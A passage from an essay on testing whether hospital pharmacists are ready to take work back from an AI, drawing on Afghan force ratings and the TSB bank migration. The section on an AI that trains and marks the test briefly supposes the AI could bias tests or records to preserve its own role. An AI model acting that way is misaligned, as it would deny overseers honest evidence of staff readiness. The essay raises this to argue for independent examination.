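A checker who misses one error in five would pass the smaller test about two times in three. That checker would almost certainly fail the larger test, but so would 38 per cent of checkers who catch exactly 95 per cent of errors in the long run. If the hospital allowed ten misses on the larger test, 99 per cent of the 95-per-cent checkers would pass, but so would 58 per cent of checkers who catch only 90 per cent. To pass fewer weak checkers and also fail fewer good ones, the hospital would have to plant more errors.

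A hospital in British Columbia went further and compared technicians with pharmacists in real work, after the technicians had all passed a similar test with planted errors and a 99.8 per cent threshold. Paluck, Thompson and Dumontet (1995), in *Pharmacy Technician Unit Dose Certification Program*, followed seven technicians and five pharmacists for seven months. Staff recorded ten errors in the 54,460 medication strips that technicians had checked and 23 in the 154,132 that pharmacists had checked. Both groups had between one and two errors per 10,000 strips, and the difference was not statistically significant.

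The result is encouraging, but we can learn little from it about how well the test predicts later performance. Nobody failed, so Paluck and colleagues could not compare people who passed with people who did not. They also relied on nurses to report errors, and warn that their count is probably too low. The strips may have contained very few errors to begin with, as at Spencer Hospital.

All these technicians had an easier task than the hypothetical hospital's pharmacists. They checked whether the package contained the right drug and dose, not whether the drug suited the patient. Oregon also excluded high-risk drugs and required a nurse or another professional to check the rest after delivery.

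Since May 2026, technicians in North Carolina have been allowed to check that an automated system has selected the right dose, if a pharmacist has reviewed the order. The North Carolina Board of Pharmacy's *July 2026 North Carolina State Newsletter* (2026) lists degrees and professional certificates as the qualifications. These show that someone once learned the work, but after six years with an AI, a hospital also needs to know how well its staff do it now.

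### A trial for the hospital pharmacy

The hypothetical hospital could combine these ideas in a trial that starts with old prescriptions, where mistakes can't hurt anyone, and ends with the AI unavailable. The lengths and numbers in this table are examples.

| Stage | Work | AI | Protection for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cases, two weeks | 500 old prescriptions per pharmacist, 100 of them with planted errors | Off | No patients involved |
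| Silent AI, eight weeks | All live prescriptions, with one planted error a day | Logs its verdicts where the pharmacists can't see them | A reviewer at the dispatch desk |
| AI off, twelve weeks | Live work on one quiet ward, then on more wards, with one planted error a day | Off and out of reach | A second pharmacist checks high-risk drugs |
| Retest, at intervals after the handover | New stored cases and planted errors in live work | Gone | Only the permanent safeguards |

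Before the first stage, pharmacists from outside the hospital agree on the right answer for every stored case. Someone removes the AI's old verdicts from the records, including allergies it inferred, because they would reveal the answers. Each pharmacist being tested works alone, without hints. The results show which kinds of error people can recognise unaided, and who needs training before the live stages begin.

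A fifth of the stored prescriptions contain errors, so pharmacists will probably be more willing to stop a prescription than in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. The live stages therefore include only one planted error a day. That gives 140 planted errors over 20 weeks, enough to judge the team but not each pharmacist.

During the silent stage, the pharmacist believes their decision is final, but a reviewer at the dispatch desk compares it with the AI's verdict before the drug leaves. On the day described earlier, the AI stopped eight prescriptions that the pharmacists had released, so the reviewer would have had to check those eight urgently. This check removes the worst ethical problem of a silent log. However, pharmacists who know about the reviewer may take less care, and the silent stage cannot replace the stage with the AI off.

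When the hospital switches the AI off, it should measure how long the pharmacists take to get the queue of prescriptions under control, as the chemical-plant proposal suggests. It must also decide who may switch the AI back on and under what conditions. After the first quiet ward, it could group the other wards by risk and randomize the order in which those in each group lose the AI. Gan and Gan propose a random order for giving teams a checker, and it works as well for taking one away. If every busy ward lost the AI in December, nobody could tell a lack of skill from the effects of winter. The Polish colonoscopy study had a similar problem.

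In the last weeks, only safeguards that the hospital intends to keep should remain. If it can't afford a second pharmacist for high-risk drugs after the handover, the team has to work without one before being declared ready, perhaps starting with the drugs where a mistake does the least harm.

### Recording mistakes before anyone corrects them

Suppose the pharmacists make a mistake with 2 per cent of prescriptions, and the AI corrects nine out of ten of these mistakes. Out of 1,000 prescriptions a day, 20 are wrong, the AI corrects 18, and two reach patients. If the hospital counts only the two, the pharmacists look ten times as safe as they would be alone.

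A manager who knew that the AI corrects 90 per cent of mistakes could divide the observed rate of 0.2 per cent by the remaining 10 per cent and get back to 2 per cent. But the result is very sensitive to the AI's success rate. The same two cases imply ten mistakes a day if the AI corrects 80 per cent, and 40 if it corrects 95 per cent. Testing the AI on 100 planted errors wouldn't measure its success rate precisely enough, since correcting 90 of them is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 83 to 94 per cent.

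The calculation also assumes that the AI catches the pharmacists' own mistakes as reliably as it catches planted ones. If it learned from the pharmacists' past decisions, it may miss some of the same mistakes they do.

Recording each decision before anyone can change it is much safer. The log needs to include the pharmacist's decision and the time, then the AI's verdict, then any correction and who made it. *Evaluation of community pharmacy tech-check-tech as a strategy for practice advancement* describes a pilot in which a technician who found a packing error wrote it down before returning the prescription for correction. The technician then sent a pharmacist the prescriptions that seemed correct. The Oregon Board of Pharmacy also required checkers to record errors, not just have them corrected.

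A log can't correct for pharmacists who check less carefully because they expect the AI to intervene. The hospital can measure this effect by comparing the silent stage with the stage without the AI.

The log also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both sides missed. On the day described earlier, the pharmacists stopped 27 prescriptions, the AI stopped 30, and 22 were the same. Suppose the senior pharmacist reviewed all 35 stopped prescriptions and found them all dangerous. The pharmacists then caught 22 of the AI's 30, or 73 per cent. If they caught the same share of all dangerous prescriptions, there were about 37 in total, and both sides missed two. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

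The estimate works only if the pharmacists and the AI miss errors independently. If both catch overdoses easily but often miss rare interactions, more than two errors got through. Planting rare interactions in the trial would show whether both tend to miss them.

### What a run without failures supports

A pharmacy that handles 1,000 prescriptions a day will handle 3,000 in a 72-hour trial. Even if none of them goes wrong, the hospital can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication. After *n* cases without it, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*, if *n* is greater than 30.

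For 3,000 prescriptions with no errors, the limit is one in 1,000. If the true error rate were one in 1,000, each prescription would have a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, and the chance that all 3,000 were correct would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. At a higher error rate, that chance would be even smaller. If one prescription were wrong, the limit would rise to about 1.6 in 1,000.

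A failure rate of one in 1,000 would still mean one failure a day at this hospital. That may be acceptable if the failure is a late vitamin tablet but not if it is a lethal overdose. The formula also depends on three conditions that a short trial can easily violate.

The trial must use representative prescriptions. If managers send the difficult ones elsewhere, the result applies only to easy prescriptions. The hospital must also be able to detect failures. If it detects only half of them, finding none in 3,000 prescriptions supports a true failure rate below two in 1,000.

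Finally, the outcomes must be independent, which is unlikely when the same tired pharmacist checks 100 prescriptions in a row. Suppose a trial covers 30 shifts of 100 prescriptions each, and outcomes within a shift have a correlation of 0.02. A common rule of thumb divides the sample size by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02, or 2.98. The 3,000 prescriptions then provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and the limit rises to three in 1,000. A trial spread over many weeks and staff members is therefore more informative than one of the same size run over a few days.

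For very rare dangers, planting errors is much more efficient than waiting for real ones. If one lethal overdose arrives a month, the hospital would need 90,000 prescriptions without a failure, about three months' work, just to support a failure rate below one a month. Only about three lethal overdoses would have arrived in that time, so the pharmacists could have caught them all by luck. But if they catch 60 out of 60 planted overdoses, the same formula supports a miss rate below 3/60, or 5 per cent, which would mean releasing fewer than one real overdose every 20 months on average. This assumes that real overdoses are no harder to spot than planted ones, and that pharmacists remain as alert when overdoses are rare.

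### How many passes are false

Even a fairly good test can produce many false passes if few teams are ready when they take it. Suppose 90 per cent of ready teams pass and 20 per cent of unready teams pass as well. For 100 teams, the results are:

| Teams that are ready | Ready teams that pass | Unready teams that pass | False passes among all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 | 8 | 13% |
| 20 | 18 | 16 | 47% |

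The test is the same in both rows. In the second, 80 unready teams take it and a fifth of them pass. Barely more than half of the passes in that row come from ready teams, but a manager who hears that the test "catches 80 per cent of unready teams" could easily assume that four out of five do.

A hospital has only one team and can't know what share of similar teams is ready, but it can make a rough estimate. If most of its pharmacists checked prescriptions by hand until recently and have been practising for months, the first row may be closer. If half of them never did the job and the supplier is withdrawing the AI next month, the second row is more realistic, and the hospital should demand more evidence before trusting a pass.

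Adding a second, different test makes a pass much more reliable. If the results were independent, 81 per cent of ready teams and 4 per cent of unready teams would pass both. With 20 ready teams in 100, about 16 ready and three unready teams would pass both, so roughly one pass in six would come from an unready team. The benefit shrinks if the tests share a weakness. For example, if neither includes an allergy error, a team that overlooks allergies may pass both.

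Retakes have the opposite effect. An unready team with a 20 per cent chance of passing each attempt has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once in three. If all 100 teams may try three times and only 20 are ready, about two-thirds of the teams that pass are unready. This assumes that the teams learn nothing between attempts. A retake after real training is reasonable, but the hospital should use new cases and keep the failed results in the record.

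The calculation also treats readiness as yes or no. As the table of planted errors showed, a team just below the standard is much more likely to pass than one far below it, but it will also do less damage. The hospital therefore needs to know whether a team passed, by how much, and which errors it missed.

### Skill to spare, and when to test again

The team described earlier loses 10 per cent of its ability each period. It had to stay at or above the minimum for four periods, until new training took effect, with three losses before the fourth period. It therefore had to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372, times the minimum.

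Gan and Gan measure ability as the square of *d′*, minus the score of people without special training, so 37 per cent more ability does not mean catching 37 per cent more errors. In their illustration, catching 90 per cent of errors with 5 per cent false alarms requires an ability of 8.31. A team that starts with 1.372 times that ability would catch about 96 per cent of errors in the first period, then 94, 92 and 90 per cent in the next three. On these assumptions, a hospital that needs a team to catch at least 90 per cent throughout would set its pass threshold at 96 per cent.

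The loss rate and the length of a period are hypothetical, and nobody has measured them for pharmacists. The calculation also assumes that the team gets no useful practice and gains no trained colleagues. After a permanent return, pharmacists check prescriptions every day, which should maintain their skill with common errors and perhaps improve it. The extra margin matters more for errors they rarely see, for experienced staff who may leave, and for any delay between the trial and the handover. If a team passes in March and the AI keeps doing the work until September, the team's skill can fade for six months before the handover.

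Knowing its own loss rate would help the hospital choose sensible intervals between tests, but a small test can't measure that rate. In one of the illustrations by Gan and Gan, a team's squared score is 2.71 and falls by 0.37 in one period. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, this drop lowers the team's hit rate from 50 to about 45 per cent. With 100 planted errors and 100 sound prescriptions, the standard error of the squared score is about 0.8, more than twice the loss. To measure the loss, the hospital would have to test many more cases, combine the results of many people, or wait longer between tests.

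A pharmacist who scores well by luck on one test is likely to score lower on the next, which can look like rapid skill loss. This effect, regression to the mean, may also have exaggerated the fall at some of the Polish clinics. Gan and Gan suggest splitting each set of cases in two and using the score on one half to correct for chance in the score on the other. They also want records of how much people practised between tests, since otherwise nobody can tell fading skill from the effect of training.

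Until such data exist, the pharmacy rules offer a reasonable starting point. The Oregon Board of Pharmacy required a random, unannounced check of at least 300 doses every month. After three passes in a row, a checker needed one only every quarter, and after four quarterly passes, every six months. Anyone who made more than one error had to pass another check within 30 days or retrain and repeat the full initial test. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Phar 7.14(4)(c)* calls for a quarterly review of each checker's accuracy over the previous 12 months. Both states required people who had not checked doses for six months to requalify.

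After several passes, longer intervals between tests make sense for work that people do daily, but not necessarily for a rare drug interaction that they last saw in the trial. The hospital could therefore test less often for common errors and keep testing for rare ones every quarter. A newly hired pharmacist should start with the monthly checks, however well the rest of the team has done.

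## Who sets the pass threshold and who applies it

A hospital can calculate how many planted overdoses a fair test needs and still set the pass threshold too low, or let the wrong people decide whether the pharmacists have reached it. In two well-documented handovers, neither involving an AI, the people who vouched for readiness had also done the preparation. Officers from the United States and its allies graded the Afghan army and police units they were training. At the British bank TSB, the company that built a new computer system confirmed that it was ready.

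### Advisers who graded their own trainees

From 2005, the military coalition in Afghanistan graded Afghan army battalions and police districts on a four-point scale to find out when they could provide security without foreign help. Officers who advised a unit or fought alongside it reported on it every month. Officials described units with the top grade as capable of "independent operations". In March 2010, 34 of 150 army units and 15 of 130 police units had that grade.

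The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, which audited American spending there, found in *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010) that 20 of 51 top-rated army units dropped at least one level within a year, as did 22 of 31 police districts. Only 11 of the 20 army units and four of the 22 police districts had regained the top grade by the end of the year. In the police, trained men left or moved to other posts, and new recruits often got no training. This is a rare direct measurement of how long a pass lasts, although the same kind of assessor gave both the earlier and later grades.

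The form also inflated grades because its scoring rule counted the wrong things, and an honest assessor could do little about that. An army battalion got the top mark for personnel because it had 795 soldiers on its books for 796 posts, although only 469 were present. A top-rated police district had ten vehicles but only three capable drivers. One adviser complained that the form showed a much higher level of competence than he was trying to report.

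Afghan units had a reason to want lower grades. After a top grade, an army unit lost many of its advisers and a police unit eventually lost all of them, along with the protection, supplies and money they brought. Army units feared that a top grade would mean "you're on your own", according to the team that validated top grades. Pharmacists who expect to lose their second checker as soon as they pass may likewise be reluctant to do well.

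By March 2010 only one police district, Baghlan-e Jadid, had gone through the whole process. It held the top grade for nine months, and in June 2009 the coalition withdrew its advisers. Nobody assessed the district directly after that, but the coalition's March 2010 summary still listed it at the top grade. When SIGAR asked to visit, American police advisers declined because the district was not secure, and coalition officials said insurgents had overrun it. A hospital that stops testing its pharmacists after the handover could likewise keep reporting an old pass.

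### From "independent" to "independent with advisors"

The coalition introduced a new scale for rating Afghan forces in April 2010, and in August 2011 it renamed the top grade from "independent" to "independent with advisors". *GAO: Lowered standards inflated ratings of Afghan forces*, a news report on an audit by the US Congress's audit office, calls this a lower threshold. The Defense Department conceded that more units had reached the top grade partly because of the new levels and the removal of some requirements for validating units. Reuters' *Lowering standards helped give positive image of ASF* (2012) reported the same finding.

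SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014) compared the standards behind the titles and reached a milder conclusion. The coalition had changed the scale four times in 16 months, but the overall standards had mostly stayed the same. Some thresholds for particular areas had fallen and others had risen. The share of critical equipment an army unit needed to reach the second-highest level for equipment fell from more than 85 per cent to 75 per cent, so a unit with 80 per cent could move up without receiving more equipment. For one police grade, the required share of officers with basic training rose from a third to a half.

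The two audits are compatible. A coalition order of November 2009 had already defined the old top grade to allow for foreign air support, medical evacuation and artillery. If "independent" units had always relied on that help, the new title described them more accurately. Dropping validation requirements was probably the more serious change, because the validators were supposed to be independent of the advisers. In the pharmacy, a grade of "ready with AI support" would be accurate and possibly useful, but the hospital would learn nothing from it about unassisted performance.

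As foreign troops left, the coalition had fewer advisers to assess anyone. The shares in this table follow from SIGAR's counts.

| | January–April 2012 | April–July 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Army units with the top grade | 20 | 93 |
| Army units not assessed | 4 | 121 |
| Top grade as a share of assessed army units | 10% | 48% |
| Police units with the top grade | 65 | 64 |
| Police units not assessed | 24 | 401 |
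| Top grade as a share of assessed police units | 19% | 55% |

The share of assessed police units with the top grade almost tripled, although one fewer unit held it, because far fewer units were assessed. Anyone who saw only the percentages would have thought the police were improving quickly. A hospital could create a similar false impression if it stopped testing the night shift and reported the pass rate of everyone else.

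New advisers tended to give a unit lower grades than their predecessors had. Officials told SIGAR that the newcomers had no access to earlier teams' observations. Some departing advisers may also have wanted to show progress after a year's work, but the audit did not test this. Headquarters reviewed every changed grade but lacked the staff to review unchanged ones, so an old, generous grade received less scrutiny than a new, stricter one.

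### The collapse of 2021

The coalition replaced the scale again in 2013. By 2015 the highest level was called "sustaining", and the Afghan army had not reached it in any category, according to The Intercept (2015). In October 2014, shortly before American and British troops left Helmand province, the coalition classified assessments that it had partly published for nine years, the Center for Public Integrity (2016) reported.

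In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops and contractors. The Afghan government was not a party to the agreement. In 2021 the Afghan army lost most of its American air support, and the contractors who maintained much of the Afghan air force left. Without working aircraft, the army struggled to supply and reinforce its outposts. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August.

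As of 2015, the army had never earned the "sustaining" grade, and its dependence on foreign help was well known, so this was not a false pass in the usual sense. *Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) Reports* lists an audit of the Afghan air force whose title includes the words "Continued U.S. Support is Needed to Sustain Forces". Politicians chose the date of the withdrawal, and a more accurate test might not have changed it. Government Executive (2017) quotes an earlier SIGAR conclusion that "politically constrained timelines" had shaped the Afghan forces from the start.

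Even a perfect measurement of skill and equipment would not have predicted how fast the Afghan forces collapsed. Many soldiers had gone unpaid, and President Ghani had repeatedly replaced senior commanders. The agreement with the Taliban gave soldiers reason to think their government would soon fall, and local commanders negotiated surrenders. Advisers had been asking about morale since 2010, but a battalion's morale while American aircraft were overhead was a poor guide to whether it would fight for a government that seemed doomed. The effects of grounded aircraft and lost confidence are hard to separate because the same decision contributed to both.

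A similar problem can arise when an AI returns work to humans. Pharmacists, for example, may pass every test and then resign because they expect the hospital to bring the AI back within a year.

### A supplier vouches for itself

TSB had about 5.2 million customers and still used the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, when the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in 2015. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known as SABIS, then built a new system for TSB, tested it and prepared to run it. TSB moved its customers to the new system over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018.

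Before the move, each senior manager signed a statement that their department was ready. The statements were identical, except that the one by Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had an extra paragraph about SABIS. Abarca had run the Spanish part of SABIS before joining TSB. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, later fined him. Its *Final Notice* (2023) explains why and traces the evidence behind that paragraph.

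Abarca relied on a letter from SABIS dated 5 April. SABIS relied on confirmations from four critical suppliers, out of 85 subcontractors. It had requested these on 4 April and received three by the next day and the fourth on 10 April. All but one mentioned unfinished tasks or tests. SABIS had not finished its own testing either, but wrote that it felt "comfortable" that it would find no cause for concern. On 17 April Abarca wrote, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board did not receive the SABIS letter.

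The regulator said the letter and the suppliers' confirmations were, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention". By the time the assurance reached the board, a supplier's expectation had become an executive's statement that SABIS was prepared, although nobody had added any evidence. A hospital director who reads "the pharmacy team is ready" should ask who tested the team, when, and with what result, and should also see the failures.

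The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) on TSB records that the board received a 972-page memorandum recommending that the move go ahead. The final report on whether the system would work reliably under heavy use arrived on the afternoon before the board met. TSB had planned to test its two data centres running together, as they would after the launch. A few weeks before the move, its technology staff accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. They did not consider this a risk, so they did not document the decision or take it to the responsible committee. After the launch, faults in how the two centres were set up to work together interrupted customers' online and mobile banking.

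The launch date also shaped the preparation. The planners worked backwards from a target of November 2017, which became impossible to meet. Almost a month before its board approved a new plan, TSB announced that it would launch in early 2018. The programme soon fell behind again, and staff departed from some of the testing principles they had just adopted. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that TSB never meant to move before it was ready, and Abarca had helped bring about the earlier postponement, but people who intend to wait can still accept weaker evidence as a date approaches.

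TSB's data arrived intact, but customers had trouble with the website, app, telephone service and branches. The problems affected 1.9 million people, and some lasted until December. TSB had no practical way to return to the Lloyds system.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how banks treat customers, fined TSB £29.75 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £18.9 million, according to the Bank of England. *Managing migration and go live risk* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023) reports that TSB also paid about £32.7 million in redress. Abarca was fined £81,620, roughly a tenth of his annual income from TSB. The regulator did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. Such penalties may make the next executive more careful, but TSB was fined more than four years after customers lost access to their accounts.

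### Match the AI, match the past, or be safe enough

TSB could at least compare its new system with written service targets. A hospital that takes work back from an AI first has to choose a standard for its pharmacists. It could require them to do as well as the AI does now, as well as pharmacists did before the hospital used the AI, or well enough to meet a minimum safe level.

Suppose that a hospital's pharmacists caught 92 of every 100 dangerous prescriptions before the AI was introduced, and that the hospital considers 95 the minimum. Suppose also that the pharmacists improve with training, while the supplier halves the AI's misses every year.

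| Time | Pharmacists catch | AI catches |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 80 | 96 |
| After one year | 90 | 98 |
| After two years | 94 | 99 |
| After three years | 96 | 99.5 |

The pharmacists beat the old human level after two years and the safe minimum after three. If people can't do much better than 97, they will never match the AI, although the gap keeps shrinking. A threshold tied to the AI's present performance can therefore postpone the return indefinitely, even when the staff are better than the hospital's pharmacists have ever been. The supplier can also raise the threshold at any time by installing an update. Freezing the threshold at the AI's score on the day the hospital decides on the return would help. In this example that score is 96, which the pharmacists would reach in the third year.

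There is still a serious argument for comparing people with the AI. If one order for a lethal overdose arrives each month, pharmacists who catch 96 per cent will release one about every two years, while an AI that catches 99.5 per cent will release one about every 17 years. Anyone who proposes the return should openly acknowledge this extra risk. The hospital may still have good reasons to go ahead, for example because it cannot find out why the AI makes its decisions or because the supplier is leaving the market. But whether those reasons justify the risk is a value judgement that cannot be made from a test score alone.

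The old human level has the advantage that the public once lived with it, but it was sometimes poor, and often nobody knows what it was. The Finnish accounting firm never measured its staff's unaided skill, whereas the Polish clinics could report a rate from before the AI because they had recorded every examination. The work may also have changed. For example, an AI may have let the hospital treat twice as many patients, with more complicated combinations of drugs.

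To set a minimum safe level, the hospital has to start from the harm it is trying to prevent and work out which errors staff must catch, and how often. An advantage of this approach is that others can challenge the reasons for the threshold. Managers may be tempted to call a level safe because their staff can reach it, and that temptation may grow as the AI improves. In an illustration by Gan and Gan, requiring people to catch at least half of all errors during an interruption adds nothing to an organisation's costs when its automated checker is mediocre, but adds about 15 per cent when the checker is very good.

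A minimum safe level seems the best basis for the pass threshold. The old human level, where known, is a useful check on whether the minimum is realistic, and the AI's score shows how much performance is likely to drop when humans take the functions back.

### If the AI trains the staff and marks the test

An AI that has run a function for years may be the most convenient teacher and examiner, because it has the case records, can generate practice questions and can mark a thousand answers in a minute. But if it took on both roles, it would have even more influence over the result than the Afghan units' advisers or SABIS had.

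| Task | What can go wrong if the AI does it | Who could do it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Training the pharmacists | They practise on cases much like those in the test | Teachers who have not seen the test |
| Keeping the records | Nobody else can reconstruct how a score came about | The hospital, with its own copy of every decision |
| Writing the test | It includes few errors of the kinds the AI overlooks | Outside pharmacists, using real incidents |
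| Scoring the answers | Every disagreement with the AI counts as a mistake | Outside pharmacists who cannot see the AI's verdicts |

The bias can lead the AI to pass people who aren't ready, if it has trained them specifically for its own test, or to fail people who are, if it grades them against its own decisions. On the day described earlier, the pharmacists stopped five prescriptions that the AI had let through. An AI that used its own decisions as the answer key would record five false alarms, even if all five prescriptions were dangerous.

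None of this requires the AI to have motives, but the supplier has financial ones. A supplier that earns a monthly fee benefits from a fail, while one that wants to drop an unprofitable product benefits from a pass. If the AI had somehow acquired a tendency to preserve its own role, control over all four tasks would give it many chances to do so, and the hospital would have no independent evidence of it.

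A small hospital may not be able to afford to separate all the tasks. The first priority is to keep an independent copy of the records, which is cheap and lets someone re-mark the test later. Coalition headquarters in Kabul had no such copy for the army, and when SIGAR asked for the reports behind the headquarters' summaries, it could not obtain a full set. The next priority is for outside pharmacists to agree on the correct answers, as in the trial described earlier. The AI can still draft practice cases, as long as the final test comes from elsewhere.

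### Examiners with no stake in the result

The two cases give only moderate support for the obvious remedy, which is to use outside examiners. In Afghanistan, separate teams validated army units before they received the top grade, but no one did this for police units. Police units lost the grade more often than army units, 71 per cent against 39. Validation may explain some of the difference, but the police also had heavy losses of personnel and less sustained support, so the comparison is weak evidence. Organisations that are short of experts also tend to put training ahead of validation. By February 2010 the coalition had moved four of the seven validation teams to training.

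TSB had its own risk and audit departments as well as outside consultants, who wrote more than 40 reports. Some of the departments' reviews covered only part of the programme or a single point in time. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that nobody seemed to have discussed these limits with the board at crucial points. An examiner therefore needs to see the actual work, choose what to examine and report directly to whoever authorises the handover. The American nuclear facilities described earlier already separate preparation, review and authorisation in much this way.

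European law does not require such an examination. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires the systems to allow effective oversight. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how people stay competent while the AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies that they are competent to work without it for a period. The World Economic Forum opinion article proposes that the rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system. That would help, but overruling one bad decision is much easier than doing the whole job.

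### Thresholds that cannot quietly move

Writing the threshold down in advance takes little effort and makes later changes visible, but it does not prevent them. TSB had 15 guiding principles for its second plan and departed from some of them within months, and Queensland Health's board loosened its exit criteria several times. SIGAR later found that the US Defense Department could not track progress at the Afghan security ministries because its goals and ratings had changed so often.

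Some changes to the scoring rules should be allowed. Coalition officials said they revised the Afghan scale because grades had become inflated and assessors did not understand the differences between levels, and both are good reasons. A hospital may also discover halfway through a trial that some of its planted overdoses are harmless. It could allow changes if someone outside the project approves them and it scores all earlier results under both the old and new rules. If the team fails under the old rule and passes under the new one, the director can see that the team passed because the rule changed.

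### Asking the people who would be harmed

Managers may be tempted to accept risks that fall on others. TSB's executives chose how much uncertainty to accept, and customers were left unable to pay their bills. Afghan civilians depended on forces whose grades they could not see. It made sense to keep secret which units were weak, but there was much less reason to hide national totals.

A patients' panel could choose the hospital's threshold, but experts would first have to translate the statistical indices for each option into outcomes. The panel might then compare passing a team that would probably release one lethal overdose every 20 months with setting a stricter threshold that would leave the AI in charge for another year. It could also decide how much worse a false pass is than a false fail.

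This remedy has a difficulty under any voting rule, because different people bear different harms. This year's patients risk being treated by an inexperienced team, while patients ten years from now risk having no human team if the AI fails. Pharmacists may lose their licences over mistakes that better preparation would have prevented. A panel drawn only from current patients could reasonably prefer to wait every year, in which case the hospital would never take the function back.

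### Unpreparedness as a pretext

The strongest objection to readiness tests comes from the history of colonial rule. Colonial governments long claimed that they would leave once the people they ruled were ready, but the governments decided when that was. In December 1960 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, declaring that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

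The people who judge others unready may also have made them so. Belgium had educated so few Congolese that Congo became independent with no African army officers and very few university graduates. In Afghanistan, the mission that trained the security forces lacked more than half its staff, and one American officer watched television police dramas to learn what to teach, according to Government Executive. An AI that takes over a function likewise removes the practice people would need to pass a test. If a hospital then cites their lack of practice as a reason to keep the AI, it is relying on a problem it created.

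But returning functions too early can injure people who had no part in the decision. Congo's army mutinied within days of independence, and civilians died in the conflicts that followed. The cause is disputed, since Belgium supported the secession of the country's richest province. The danger is simpler in a pharmacy, where a patient who receives ten times the intended dose can be harmed even if a human approved it.

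The analogy is closest where the function is a form of self-government. A people that runs its own affairs badly suffers much of the harm itself and has a right to make its own mistakes. The same argument has some force when a town wants to resume deciding who gets its housing benefits, but very little in air traffic control, where passengers have no say in who directs their aircraft.

In some cases, an organisation can return authority to people before they can do all the work. The town's council could start setting the rules at once and let the AI calculate payments under them while staff learn to do the calculations. This would meet part of the objection, but only if the council can check the calculations and replace the supplier. Afghanistan's government formally commanded its air force but could not keep the aircraft flying without foreign contractors.

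### Who has to prove what

The remaining remedy is to set a date for the return and let it go ahead unless someone shows that it would be dangerous. An uncertain result then no longer blocks the return. Suppose the pharmacists catch 94 of 100 planted overdoses. Their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 88 to 97 per cent, so the test can't settle whether they meet a threshold of 95 per cent. The AI would keep the function if the pharmacists had to prove they were ready, but under this remedy the function returns to them, because those who want to keep the AI can't prove danger.

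Which rule is better depends on the consequences of a mistake. Where errors are reversible, as with many benefit payments, the burden of proof should usually fall on those who want to delay the handover, because officials can correct a wrong payment more easily than they can make up for years without practice. If one error can kill, the team should have to show that it is ready, and the hospital should pay for a test large enough to show it.

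Setting a date also makes managers more likely to pay for trainers and new staff, because they know when the work is coming. But it carries a risk, as it did at TSB, where managers chose the original date on very little information and said it had acted as a "forcing mechanism" to make people work quickly. A deadline is useful only if someone who doesn't have to defend the schedule can stop the return.

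The outside examiner could have the power to delay the return, but would have to name the error that staff can't yet catch reliably, show the test results and say what training would help. The delay would apply only to the work affected, so the pharmacists might take over ordinary prescriptions in March while the AI kept chemotherapy. It would expire after, say, three months unless a new test showed the same weakness. If the weakness remained after two extensions, the hospital would need to change the training or recruit people who already had the skill.
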